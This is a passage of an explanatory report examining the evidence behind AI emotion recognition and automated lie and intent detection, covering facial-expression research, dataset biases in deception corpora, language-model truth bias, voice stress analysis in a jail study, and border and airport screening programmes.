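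Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review finds that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But it also finds that expressions of the same emotion vary across cultures, situations and people, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions or none.

Even professional actors don't closely follow the predicted facial patterns when they portray emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. Viewers also judged many of the faces differently once they had read the scenario. Many datasets consist of acted emotion, which is weak evidence about felt emotion.

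In the largest study on the other side, Cowen and colleagues (2021) ran neural networks on six million ordinary videos from 144 countries to find out which of 16 types of facial expression occurred in which social contexts. Awe was more common in videos of fireworks, for example, and concentration in videos of martial arts. These associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) reprints part of the study's abstract.

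This is much better evidence about everyday life than posed photographs, and it counts against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs. But the network learned to name expressions from English-speaking raters in India, so "awe" means a face that those raters would call awed. Nobody recorded what the people in the videos felt. A wedding guest may smile because she is happy or because someone is filming her. The study also compared averages over six million videos, and a stable average pattern can still be a poor guide to any one video.

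### Why machine learning has not settled the dispute

In 2026, Barrett and colleagues reviewed machine learning research from both camps in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to InternetUA, they concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples their designers gave them. A network trained on pictures sorted into six emotions will sort new pictures into the same six, even if they poorly describe what people feel, because it has no way to indicate that a category doesn't exist.

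Barrett helped found one of the two camps, so the review is not neutral, but other experiments illustrate the same problem. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) analysed three datasets in two ways. Classifiers trained on emotion labels could find differences between the labelled groups, but programs that grouped the same data without the labels mostly produced different groups. This means that a classifier's success is weak evidence that its categories exist in nature. It doesn't prove that the emotion categories are unreal, because programs that work without labels look for the largest differences in the data, which may be differences between people.

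Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier study that had matched patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories (*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*). When they made fewer assumptions about how the data varied, they no longer found those matches and saw large differences between individuals. Barrett was an author of this paper and of Azari's, and the predictions in both papers came from the theory of constructed emotion.

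*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) compared human ratings on 34 emotion categories and 14 broader dimensions with 30 components of the emotion representation in a multimodal AI model, one that handles pictures or video as well as text. The representation was organised mainly by category, but the categories blended into one another. One component, for instance, correlated with anxiety, excitement and fear. The paper presents this as support for semantic space theory, a middle position in which emotion concepts are both distinct and graded. Since models learn from what people have written and labelled, the result is better evidence about how people organise emotion concepts than about what a stranger's face reveals.

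Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) tried to combine the two theories, arguing that evidence from both could then converge. Barrett and colleagues replied in *The theory of constructed emotion* that the two are irreconcilable, and that dividing emotion into physical states and subjective feelings misrepresents their view. Buyers of emotion software don't have to wait for this dispute to be settled, because they can test whether a particular system agrees with what particular people report.

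### How the systems perform

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested eight commercial face-reading programs on 937 videos of the six classic emotions. Overall, the programs were right 48% to 62% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among six answers. The best two came close to human observers on posed expressions. All eight did worse on spontaneous expressions, though still better than chance.

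In *The emotion–facial expression link*, Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) used a stricter standard, people's own reports of their feelings. They filmed people during tasks designed to provoke emotions and asked them what they had felt. Both human viewers and an automatic classifier were poor at inferring those reports from the spontaneous expressions. The human viewers' poor results suggest that the expressions often didn't contain enough information to infer the feeling, in which case a better classifier would not help much.

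Errors can also differ between groups. Lauren Rhue (2018) ran about 400 official team portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's system scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. A real difference in anger is an unlikely explanation because the portraits were all taken for the same purpose, though Rhue did not know what the players felt, and smiling is only one part of an expression. The systems may have learned the difference from human labellers. In a 2003 experiment by Hugenberg and Bodenhausen, white Americans with stronger implicit prejudice saw anger linger longer on Black faces than on white ones.

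Voice systems have a similar problem with labels. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* lists several widely used speech collections that rely on a fixed set of basic emotions. In one, TESS, two actresses say the same short phrases in seven emotional styles. If the training and test sets both include recordings of each actress, a model can score very well by learning how each one performs anger. Another collection, MELD, consists of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, and its labels record what viewers thought the fictional characters felt.

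A voice system may also rely on a speaker's words rather than their tone of voice. Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, found that large speech models had become much better at predicting how positive listeners thought a speaker sounded. Much of this improvement came from the models learning to pick up words from the sound. Using words is sensible if the aim is to judge a conversation, but it is a confound if the seller claims to detect feelings that a caller isn't expressing in words.

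Language models can use far more of the situation. Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six of them five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which involve reading about a situation and judging what someone would feel or should do. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people, and models have improved a great deal since then. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) also reports close agreement between models and people about how emotional various materials are. These results show impressive emotional knowledge, but the correct answers come from experts, theory or average ratings, so the studies don't test whether a model can recognise what a particular person feels.

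*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which reviews 30 papers before testing models that handle both pictures and text, warns that different emotion tasks measure different behaviours and can support different conclusions. This matters more when a picture includes context. A model that says a man at a funeral is sad will usually be right, but it could have given the same answer without looking at him. A researcher can test whether his face adds anything by hiding it and comparing the model's scores with and without it. The most important cases are those where the face and the setting conflict, such as a mourner who looks relieved.

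### Which answer should count as correct?

All these tests need something to compare the system's answers with. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025) explains that this is harder for emotion than for memory, because a memory test has right answers, while only you know how anxious you are.

Asking people is the most direct way to find out what they feel. It works best soon after the event and when they have no reason to lie, as in a laboratory. A job applicant asked whether the interview made her angry has a reason to say no even if it did. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 2, and some struggle to name what they feel.

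Bodily signals such as sweating and heart rate are harder to fake, but they don't closely match what people say they feel. A racing heart can come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs. *The rise of super-emotional intelligence* argues that machines might one day surpass human experts at perceiving emotion, but it acknowledges that the available channels measure physiology, movement and sound rather than emotion.

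Researchers can also label people by their situation, for example by calling everyone who watches a disgusting film "disgusted". This ensures that something relevant has happened to them, but some viewers will laugh instead. Reactions also depend on the setting, so people who would fear a tiger in a forest enjoy seeing one at a zoo.

Asking observers is the cheapest way to label what people feel, but observers can be wrong even when they are confident or professionally experienced. At the trial of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008, a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze indicated guilt. InternetUA reports that Barrett and colleagues' conclusions about reading feelings and guilt from faces helped stop her execution in 2022, although an appeals court refused this year to overturn the conviction.

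The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion as well as its labels. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026), Ryan Sangbaek Kim tested whether findings about emotion in 351,734 written narratives held under a different measure, and found that they did not fully hold.

Keeping only the episodes in which self-report, body, situation and observers all agree would make the labels more trustworthy, but it would leave out people who hide their feelings, feel two things at once or react unusually. A system would therefore perform better on the test than in an office. A better test would keep every episode and report the system's agreement with each measure separately.

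A developer might object that people can have emotions they don't notice, so software could be right when it contradicts them. Some researchers do distinguish a state of fear from the experience of feeling afraid. But a developer who claims to detect the state would have to use it to predict something else, such as how the person will behave in the next few minutes. Without such a prediction, the objection is no better than the VibraImage director's remark that Wright was aggressive without knowing it.

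### Claims a developer could defend

Many products are useful without any claim about feelings. A car can warn a driver whose eyes have been closed for two seconds, and the manufacturer only has to show that the software detects closed eyes, including in poor light and behind glasses.

An advertising agency may want to know whether customers will find an actor's smile friendly. Because the agency is predicting customers' impressions, observers' labels are the right ones to use if the observers resemble the customers. Software trained on labels from English speakers in India may need new labels for an audience in Brazil.

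Claims about feelings have to be more modest. A developer who has compared the software's output with people's own reports of their feelings could say how much a scowl raises the probability of anger among similar people in the same setting. That result would not justify telling a manager that a particular employee is angry, and EU law forbids most emotion recognition at work in any case.

The most promising claim is that a system can track one person's feelings over time. Suppose a patient agrees to record short videos and rate her mood every evening for two months. A program could be trained on the first month and used to predict her ratings in the second. It would have to outperform a program that always predicts her average rating, and another that uses only the day of the week and how she slept. If it did, she and her therapist would have evidence that her face and voice carry information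 about what she reports feeling, but not that the program works for anyone else.

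## Do AI lie detectors detect lies?

A lie detector that watches the face usually has to infer a feeling from the face, as emotion-reading software does, and then infer a lie from the feeling. Even a system that recognised fear perfectly couldn't distinguish a liar's fear of being caught from an honest suspect's fear of being disbelieved. The second inference would be reliable only if liars showed some sign that honest people don't, and psychologists have looked for one since at least the 1960s.

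### Does lying leave signs?

In 1969 Ekman and Friesen proposed that liars cannot fully suppress emotions such as guilt and anxiety, which leak through the face and body. Samuels, Rugolon and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Detection in Dyadic Exchanges Using Multimodal Machine Learning*, report that several notable researchers have since moved from this leakage theory to explanations based on mental effort. A liar has to invent a consistent story and keep the truth out of it, and the strain may show, for instance in wider pupils. In other theories, liars watch their listeners and adjust their behaviour to look honest. These theories can make opposite predictions, since a frightened liar might fidget while a careful one might keep still, and Samuels and colleagues cite research that found each pattern.

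In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined the research on 158 possible cues to lying. *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) summarises their findings. Liars on average gave fewer details, made fewer spontaneous corrections and sounded more tense, and some differences were larger when liars had a stronger motive. But many cues had little or no relation to lying, and the evidence for non-verbal cues was especially thin.

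A cue can be linked to lying and still be nearly useless for judging one person. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a single word-based cue of the average strength found in early computer studies would correctly sort 55.2% of statements when half are lies. The paper also cites an estimate that combining several cues could in theory raise this to about 68%.

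Micro-expressions are fleeting expressions that Ekman thought could reveal a hidden emotion. In *Automated Deception Detection from Videos*, Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) advise against using them to detect lies for now, because both honest people and liars show them, and they occur too rarely and vary too much to help. Dinges and colleagues also tried to train software to classify micro-expressions, without judging whether the person was lying. It was right about 80% of the time on the databases it had trained on and no better than guessing on another.

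People are poor lie detectors too. Bond and DePaulo (2006) found that they correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio et al., 2023) argues that lies must be detectable because a few "wizards" score above 90%. But someone who guesses on a ten-statement test has about a 1 in 93 chance of getting at least nine right. A researcher who tests thousands of people should therefore expect dozens of apparent wizards, and would have to retest them to find out whether any are real. Low human accuracy doesn't prove that lies leave no signs, though, because software can detect things people miss, such as a patient's race in an X-ray, which radiologists can't see.

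Polygraph examiners try to get around the limits of human observation by recording signals such as heart rate, blood pressure and how well the skin conducts electricity, which they then have to interpret. In the control question technique, the examiner compares a suspect's reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions. In the less common concealed information test, the examiner asks about details that only the culprit should know, so the test is meant to detect knowledge rather than lies.

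In a 2003 review, the National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided the people tested have not learned how to beat them. It expected screening tests, which are not about a specific incident, to be less accurate. It also found the theory behind the polygraph weak, because fear of a false accusation can produce the same reactions as guilt.

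Unlike the polygraph, video systems have no sensors on the skin and usually no trained interviewer. Dinges and colleagues point out that the public video collections contain no control questions either, so software trained on them cannot compare a person's answer under suspicion with their ordinary behaviour.

### How do researchers know who was lying?

The developer of an AI lie detector needs recordings labelled "lie" or "truth". If researchers tell volunteers to lie, they know which statements should be false, but the volunteers have little to lose. People who lie in court or at a police station risk serious consequences, but researchers can seldom confirm that they lied. According to Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, the main public video collections deal with this problem in different ways.

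| Collection | People | Recordings | What the speakers were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MU3D | 80 | 320 | Describing people they liked or disliked, truthfully or not, as instructed |
| Bag-of-Lies | 35 | 325 | Describing pictures, and choosing each time whether to lie |
| Box of Lies | 26 | 1,049 | Describing hidden objects in a game on a US talk show |
| DOLOS | 213 | 1,675 | Making true or false claims on a British comedy game show |
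| Real-life Trial | 56 | 121 | Mostly testifying in court |

MU3D has the most careful design. Everyone in it tells two truths and two lies, so identifying a speaker's sex or ethnicity doesn't help a program detect lies. Box of Lies is much less balanced. Of its 1,049 recordings, 862 are labelled as lies, so a program that called everything a lie would be 82% accurate. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) explains that the dataset's makers labelled a passage deceptive when they could not tell whether it was true.

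People told to lie may not produce an entirely false statement. Loconte and colleagues note that people who invent a story often borrow from real memories, and that truthful accounts can contain false details. In their review of 289 reports on detecting lies in text, only 12.46% used statements that someone could fully verify. About 26% inferred whether statements were lies from something else, such as a court's decision or an observer's impression. Observers' impressions are particularly bad labels because observers are right 54% of the time.

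Dinges and colleagues recorded people lying without being told to, in a way that let the researchers verify the lies. They paid participants according to the die roll each one reported, from one euro for a one to five euros for a five, and nothing for a six. A webcam recorded both the roll and the claim, so the researchers knew who had lied. But the most anyone could gain by lying was five euros. Dinges and colleagues found lies in this experiment and the other low-stakes collections harder to detect than those in the courtroom clips. Serious lies may produce stronger signs, or something besides lying may make the courtroom clips easy to sort.

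### The courtroom clips

*Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) presented the collection, which contains 121 clips averaging 28 seconds, 61 labelled as lies and 60 as truth. The researchers took most labels from the outcome of the case. If a court had found a defendant guilty, they labelled clips of the defendant and of witnesses testifying in the defendant's favour as deceptive, and clips of other witnesses as truthful. Some defendants also appear in truthful clips, answering questions about facts that the police had verified. Other truthful clips show exonerated people and come from the website of the Innocence Project, an organisation that works to free the wrongly convicted.

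These labels depend on the courts being right. If a jury convicts an innocent man who denied a murder, his denial counts as a lie in the collection. Under the same rules, the exonerated people's denials at their original trials would have counted as lies until a court cleared them. A witness who believes a guilty friend's alibi would also count as a liar.

The two groups of clips differ in other ways. Many of the lies come from defendants and many of the truths from witnesses, and defendants and witnesses have different things to say. In the two sample transcripts the researchers print, the truthful speaker describes a robbery, and the deceptive one denies any part in a woman's disappearance. A classifier could do well by recognising denials. The clips of exonerated people also have the same problem as the mugshots, because they come from a source that supplied only truthful examples.

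Two people coded each speaker's expressions and gestures by hand, and the researchers combined these codes with word counts. They tried two algorithms on eight sets of cues, and accuracy ranged from 50.4% to 76.0%. With all the cues together, one algorithm scored 75.2% and the other 50.4%, so the result depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. Three human judges who watched the full clips scored between 54% and 60%. The software had an advantage over the judges because it was trained on the other 120 clips before each test, while the judges had seen no labelled examples.

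Later papers reported much higher scores on the same clips. Camara and colleagues list accuracies of 97%, 99% and 100%, though they call the method behind the 100% result vague. A broader review by Constâncio and colleagues covered 81 studies of machine lie detection that used many kinds of data. Reported performance ranged from 51% to 100%, with 19 studies above 90%.

*Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, by Mambreyan, Punskaya and Hatice Gunes, gives a simple reason for suspicion, which is that clips of women are labelled "lie" more often than clips of men. Mambreyan's summary of the project, *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, puts the share at 64.5% of the 76 clips of women and 26.7% of the 45 clips of men. The difference isn't evidence about women in general, since several of the best-known defendants in the collection, such as Jodi Arias, happen to be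 women.

The researchers trained a classifier to recognise a speaker's sex from how points in the video moved. They then used it as a lie detector, without training it on lying, by counting "female" results as "lying" and "male" results as "honest".

| Trained to recognise | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 64.6% | 59.3% |
| Lies | 57.4% | 69.3% |

The sex classifier had the better accuracy and the lie classifier the better AUC. The higher AUC is weak evidence that the lie classifier had learned something more than sex, because the sex classifier sometimes got a person's sex wrong. In this collection, a program that always identified sex correctly and labeled every woman's statement a lie would flag 49 of the 61 lies and clear 33 of the 60 truths, for an accuracy and an AUC of about 68% each. The lie classifier's AUC of 69.3% is hardly any better.

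Sex does not explain every result. When Mambreyan used the hand-coded expressions instead, seven algorithms scored between 72% and 78% when trained on lie labels, and between 60% and 65% when trained on sex labels. The difference could come from lying, from the contrast between defendants and witnesses, or from recognising individuals. Camara and colleagues removed unsuitable clips and found that one person appeared in 21 of the remaining 110. If that person's clips were in both the training and test data, a classifier could score higher by recognising the person.

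Camara and colleagues' own network scored 68.6% on those 110 clips. Calling every woman a liar and every man honest would have been correct for 77 of them, or 70%, based on the proportions they published.

Mambreyan and Punskaya also ran leading methods on a dataset without this imbalance, where they did no better than chance. This fits the explanation that the methods had relied on bias, though the second dataset also has different people and different lies. A more direct test would be to balance the courtroom clips. Keeping equal numbers of lies and truths for each sex would leave 78 clips, which is very few for training a neural network but enough to expose a classifier that uses only sex.

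### Testing on other people's lies

If software has learned to recognise lying, it should still work on collections it wasn't trained on. Guo and colleagues trained models on the faces and voices in some collections and tested them on others. Their best method averaged 59.7% accuracy. When they trained and tested on the courtroom clips alone, their best model reached 76%. But within MU3D, where speakers' sex doesn't help predict who is lying, none of these models exceeded about 58%. So the drop across collections partly reflects how well these methods work when the data are balanced.

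Voice models trained on the two laboratory collections, MU3D and Bag-of-Lies, looked more promising. They were right about 64% to 69% of the courtroom clips, depending on how the researchers ordered the training data. Perhaps liars in both settings share some quality of voice. But a voice also reveals the speaker's sex, and Mambreyan and Punskaya found that Bag-of-Lies has a sex imbalance too. If the models had learned a general sign of lying, they should also have done well on the talk-show clips, but they scored between 43% and 58%.

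Researchers now hold an annual contest on this problem. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) describes an entry in the first contest that reached 63% in one stage and 60% in the other. Zhu and colleagues report that 18 teams took part in the 2026 contest and that the winner was right 71.35% of the time. Its program turned measurements of the face into written descriptions, which a large language model analysed for signs of strain and suppressed emotion. The second-placed team was right only 57.62% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is low if either is low, was 7.69%. Those two figures imply that about 97% of its correct answers were the same verdict, so it probably gave that verdict for nearly every clip.

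The winner's score is the best evidence so far that something learned from one set of filmed liars can carry over to another. But it is the highest of 18 results, and the organisers give no score for a program that knows only each speaker's sex. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 71% has to do with lying.

Lying may look different from person to person. In *Detecting deception using machine learning with facial expressions and pulse rate*, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each volunteer and reported accuracies between 75% and 80%. No cue was among the five most important for every volunteer. Andrews and colleagues object that the study had only four participants and that its accuracy cannot establish that particular facial movements are evidence of deception. Even if the result is correct, the method would be hard to use, because an employer screening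 a job applicant would first need recordings of that applicant telling known lies.

### Lies in writing

Text seems to be a better source, since a liar has to choose what to say. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 models that classify written or transcribed statements and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, after adjusting the results to a test in which half the statements are lies. People who score statements by hand, using checklists of features such as the amount of detail, reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues conclude that accuracy at detecting lies from words may not be able to exceed 70 to 75%.

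The agreement between such different methods is suggestive, but an average doesn't show the highest score possible. Wrong labels can lower a detector's score and confounds can raise it, so the limit for real lies could be above or below 74%. There is reason to suspect confounds, because a quarter of the reports used one family of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A classifier that separates them may have learned how paid workers write, or how people describe a hotel they have never visited. That could still help a travel website remove paid fakes, but it wouldn't help a detective tell whether a hotel guest is lying.

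How researchers collected the data mattered more than which model they used. After adjusting for other differences, Loconte and colleagues estimate 62% accuracy on data from face-to-face experiments, though this figure is very uncertain, and 80.5% on data from online ones. They suggest that online studies do better because they supply more training examples. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset. Accuracy on these datasets was 4.7 percentage points lower on average, but in some studies it fell to chance, for example when a model trained on lies about opinions was tested on lies about intentions.

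Language models that researchers had trained further on labelled lies did 3.5 points better than older statistical methods. Large language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, did 1.2 points worse. Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in March 2025, so these figures don't cover models released since then.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made the same comparison on three collections of transcripts and reviews. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o a few labelled examples and asked it to classify the texts. They also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on each collection.

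| Text | GPT-4o, given examples | RoBERTa, trained on the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Courtroom transcripts | 79.6% | 76.3% |
| MU3D transcripts | 55.7% | 67.9% |
| Hotel reviews | 74.5% | 88.1% |

GPT-4o beat the trained model only on the trials, where its training data may have included news of the outcomes. The trials were public, some were famous, and the sample transcript about the disappearance names the missing woman, Laci. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues asked their human judges whether they already knew the trials. A test of a language model needs a similar precaution, such as removing names or using cases from after its training. Prior exposure can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because RoBERTa did nearly as well, probably in part by distinguishing denials from witness accounts.

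Two models that could process video also did poorly, scoring between 50% and 52% on both the courtroom clips and MU3D when given only the video.

Language models also tend to favour one answer, and which one they favour depends on the task. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged 59% to 64% of statements true, while AI models judged 67% to 99% true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step judged statements true less often than other models, but still more often than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, were good at recognising true statements but poor at recognising lies.

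Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found that a single model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, leaned toward believing people in some settings and disbelieving them in others. In 12 studies, they gave the model various invented identities and had it judge recordings of people. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when speakers described their feelings about friends, and it called 71.7% of those statements true. When it judged interviews with people suspected of cheating, it called more than three-quarters of them liars. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a university news report on the research, adds that in one study the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths.

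If half the speakers lie, those two figures average out to 53%, which is close to guessing. But if only one speaker in ten lies, the model would be right about 26% of the time, because it would accuse four out of five honest people. Markowitz and Levine found a worse result with one set of interviews, which people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. When they set the share of liars to a realistic level, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%. Its judgments seem to have depended more on the situation, an interrogation about cheating, than on what the speaker said or did.

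Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o are several generations old, and a current model might well understand a suspect's story better. It still cannot detect a sign of lying that a 30-second clip doesn't contain, and it is more likely to recognize the case from its training data.

### Checking the story instead of the speaker

All these systems judge how a statement looks, sounds or reads. The alternative is to find out whether the statement is true, and Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, calls fact-checking the gold standard for this.

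Suppose a man files an insurance claim for a camera he says was stolen in Lisbon on 3 May. A demeanour detector would score his face, voice or choice of words as he told the story. An investigator would ask for the receipt, the police report and the boarding pass, none of which requires observing him. If the airline's records show that he flew home on 2 May, they are better evidence that his story is false than any score in this field could provide.

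An interview can combine the two approaches. Liars tend to avoid details that someone could check, but Loconte and colleagues calculate that counting such details classifies only about 60% of statements correctly. These details are useful mainly because the investigator can check them. Interviewers can also make lying more mentally demanding. Loconte and colleagues cite 71% accuracy for such interviews, compared with 56% for standard ones.

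Language models may be more useful for checking statements against records than for judging demeanour. A model could compare the man's account with his documents and list the contradictions with page references. It could make mistakes, but the investigator could find them by checking each reference. Many statements can't be checked this way. For example, no record will show whether a woman in an MU3D clip likes the friend she is describing.

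A contradiction doesn't prove a lie either, because the man may have mixed up the dates. But he can answer it by producing a later boarding pass, or by pointing out that the airline has confused him with his brother. If software flags his eyebrow movements as those of a liar, he can't produce anything to show the insurer that they weren't.

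## What happened when lie and intent screening was tried in the field?

To test a lie detector outside the laboratory, researchers need an independent way to find out who lied. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) describes a 2006 study in Oklahoma that used urine tests for this. The study tested two programs that many US police departments had bought, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA). The makers of such programs say that the stress of lying changes the voice in ways that software can measure.

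The team interviewed 319 men who had arrived at the Oklahoma County jail within the previous 24 hours. It asked whether they had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP in the past 72 hours, and then took a urine sample. Both manufacturers had approved the questions. The men had a real reason to lie, and few people forget taking cocaine two days ago, so a denial followed by a positive test is good evidence of a lie.

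On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truthful answers. Damphousse's *Voice Stress Analysis* combines these two rates into an overall accuracy of about 50%, no better than chance. About 85% of the programs' verdicts were correct, but calling every answer truthful would have been correct about 90% of the time.

The interviewers, who had a week's training, read the output themselves. Certified examiners from the two companies then read it independently.

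| Program and reader | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA, interviewers | 19.8% | 10.2% |
| CVSA, company examiner | 19.4% | 26.9% |
| LVA, interviewers | 14.9% | 4.8% |
| LVA, company examiners | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The interviewers flagged lies two to three times as often as truthful answers, so their verdicts may have contained some information. But the company examiners flagged truthful answers more often than lies. If the information had come from the software, the examiners should have done at least as well as the interviewers, who were beginners. The interviewers may have done better because they had met the men and heard them answer.

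### Deterring lies without detecting them

The researchers had told the men that a computer program would detect deceptive answers. Among the 215 who tested positive for at least one drug, 14% had denied using any. In an earlier survey at the same jail, which used pen and paper instead of voice software, 40% of the 122 men who tested positive had denied using any. The researchers told both groups in advance that they would be expected to give urine samples, so the threat of a test doesn't explain the difference.

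People answer more honestly if they believe someone can check their answers, even if the equipment doesn't work. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect. The men might have answered just as honestly with the computer switched off, provided they believed it worked.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers did not assign men to the two surveys at random, the surveys were more than two years apart, and the earlier one took 20 minutes while the later one took five. The 14% also includes only men who denied all drug use, so a man who admitted smoking marijuana but hid his cocaine use counts as honest. Among cocaine users, the share who lied about cocaine fell only from 52% to 46%. The fall was much larger for marijuana, from 33% to 11%, perhaps because admitting it seemed less risky.

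Deterrence may also fade once people learn that the software can't detect their lies. An interrogator who trusts the device can use a false result to pressure an innocent suspect. Damphousse mentions reports of false confessions in investigations that used voice stress software.

British officials tried similar technology on people claiming benefits. ITPro's *Lie detectors to combat benefit fraud* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions offered £1.5 million for 15 local projects after positive results from seven pilots. The software checked callers' voices for changes, and operators also learned questioning techniques and a form of behavioural analysis. A second phase ran from late 2008 through 2009.

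If such a project uncovers more fraud, the cause could be the software's verdicts, the operators' better questions or the callers' fear of the software. To separate these effects, a council could train all its operators the same way, give every caller the same warning, and secretly replace half of the software's verdicts with random ones. If the real verdicts led to no more confirmed fraud than the random ones, the software would add nothing beyond deterrence.

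Adams, Oldfield and colleagues (2010) interviewed staff, claimants and potential claimants in four areas for *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, part of the official evaluation. Interviews can show how the software affected the calls, but not whether its assessments were correct. The government dropped the technology in 2010 because the pilots had not shown consistent benefits.

### Automated interviews at borders

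Two projects proposed to question travellers by computer. In iBorderCtrl, which the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019, an animated border guard would ask questions over a webcam before the journey, and software would score tiny facial movements for signs of deception. The developers' laboratory test had only 32 volunteers, some of whom played liars, and they reported about 75% accuracy on people the software had not been trained on. If that means 24 correct verdicts out of 32, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 58% to 87%, even for similar volunteers telling similar lies.

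Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's documents. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the funding agency had wrongly withheld some of the material but could keep other parts secret to protect the developers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023. Outsiders cannot check how a developer labelled and tested its data if it keeps that information secret, even if it has good commercial reasons to do so.

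AVATAR, a kiosk from the University of Arizona, also uses an animated interviewer, and sensors that record the traveller's voice, eyes and movements. Officials tried it at the Nogales crossing in Arizona and at Bucharest airport in the early 2010s. Its developers have reported accuracies of roughly 60% to 80%. Measuring accuracy on real travellers would require knowing who had lied. For some questions, customs officers could find out by searching every traveller's bags, including those of people the kiosk had cleared. But a search often wouldn't show whether someone had lied about what they planned to do after crossing the border.

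### Why intentions are harder to label than lies

A urine test could check the Oklahoma men's denials of past drug use, but no such test exists for intentions. People can drop their plans, so a peaceful flight doesn't prove that a passenger had peaceful intentions.

Acting on a prediction makes it even harder to test. Suppose software flags a man at an airport, officers question him, and he flies home without incident. He may have been harmless, or he may have planned an attack and lost his nerve when questioned. The records would be the same in both cases. To find out how often such flags are right, officers would have to let some flagged passengers board without extra checks, which no airport would do if it took the flags seriously.

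One way around the problem is to assign volunteers an intention, as the US Department of Homeland Security did in Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), a project to detect "malintent" (the intention to cause harm). According to In These Times' *Uncle Sam’s ‘Mal-intent’*, some volunteers in a 2008 test had no harmful intent, some had harmful intent but no device, and some had to smuggle a "disruptive device" past thermal cameras and heart monitors.

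Weinberger reported in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S* (2011) that the department had just finished a first round of FAST field tests at a secret location that was not an airport. A spokesman said staff were still analysing the results. The department claimed around 70% accuracy in laboratory tests. If FAST were also 70% accurate on innocent people, it would wrongly flag about 300 of every 1,000 who walked past.

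The volunteers' labels were certain because the researchers had assigned them, but the labels showed only who was following an instruction. A volunteer with a pretend device has a task to remember and perhaps some fear of failing it, but he doesn't expect to die or go to prison. A sensor that responds to the strain of performing a task could do well in this test and still miss a calm attacker. It might also flag a father keeping track of three children and their passports. The psychologist Tom Ormerod pointed out that an iris scan or fingerprint check is enough to raise most legitimate travellers' heart rates.

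### SPOT and the wrong kind of success

The largest attempt to detect intent used people rather than software. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007. The officers watched queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, and gave a passenger points for each one. They searched passengers who had enough points and asked them casual questions. If a passenger's points passed a second threshold, or the officers found something such as a false passport, they called the police.

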